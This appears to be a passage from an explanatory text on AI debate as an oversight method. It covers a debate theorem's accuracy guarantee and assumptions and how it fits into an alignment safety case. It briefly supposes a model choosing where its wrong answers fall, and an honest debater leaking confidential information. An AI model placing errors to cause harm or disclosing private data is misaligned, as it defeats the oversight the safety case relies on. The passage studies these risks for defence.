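Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if training comes close enough to an equilibrium of this game, Alice answers correctly on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions from the training distribution. The proof assumes that, on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, Alice can find a stable argument and answer all the smaller claims in it, where d is the number of rounds of splitting. With ε = 0.01, ρ = 4 and d = 3, the theorem guarantees more than 95% accuracy, but only if the conditions on Alice fail on at most about one question in 25,600 and neither debater can gain as much as 0.00004 by changing strategy, where one round's reward can be as large as 1.

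If Alice has no stable argument, an honest Bob can still keep her average reward low when she answers wrongly. The method then rejects some correct answers, much as a verifier rejects correct answers that a self-proving model can't prove. Alice's average reward also shows whether training has succeeded, provided Bob is playing well. Testable learning is similar, because the failure of a guarantee to apply can be detected from the data.

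Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the bound on how much more includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each step. For two claims this factor is 64, and for ten it is about a billion. The theorem has also needed a correction, because the first version defined stability in a way that made the main proof wrong. Three of the authors found and fixed the mistake. Developers who rely on theorems to argue that a system is safe will need to have those theorems checked as carefully as the system.

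#### From a theorem to a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for a system trained by debate. A debate theorem can support only part of such an argument. To use the one above, a developer would also need evidence that:

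- training came close enough to an equilibrium;
- people judged the final, simple claims correctly;
- the questions in deployment resemble those in training;
- the remaining wrong answers, up to 5% of the total, can't cause serious harm, even if the model chooses where they fall.

Continued training can help with the third point, and limiting the system to low-stakes decisions can help with the fourth. But the uncertainties add up. If a developer is 95% sure of each of the four points and doesn't know how they are related, they can conclude only that all four hold with probability at least 80%.

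*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that an honest debater can follow the rules and still disclose information that it should have kept private. A safety case for a system with access to confidential records would need a separate argument about disclosure, because the debate theorem concerns only whether the answers are correct.

Buhl and colleagues say their argument is "not strong with current techniques" and present it mainly as a way to identify missing research. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries. Alignment researchers have mostly treated a safety case as a justification that developers write after building a system, whereas engineers in those industries use it throughout a system's life to identify and reduce hazards. For a system trained by debate,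 this would mean working out before training which wrong answers could do serious harm, and designing the system and its permitted uses so that a 5% error rate is tolerable.
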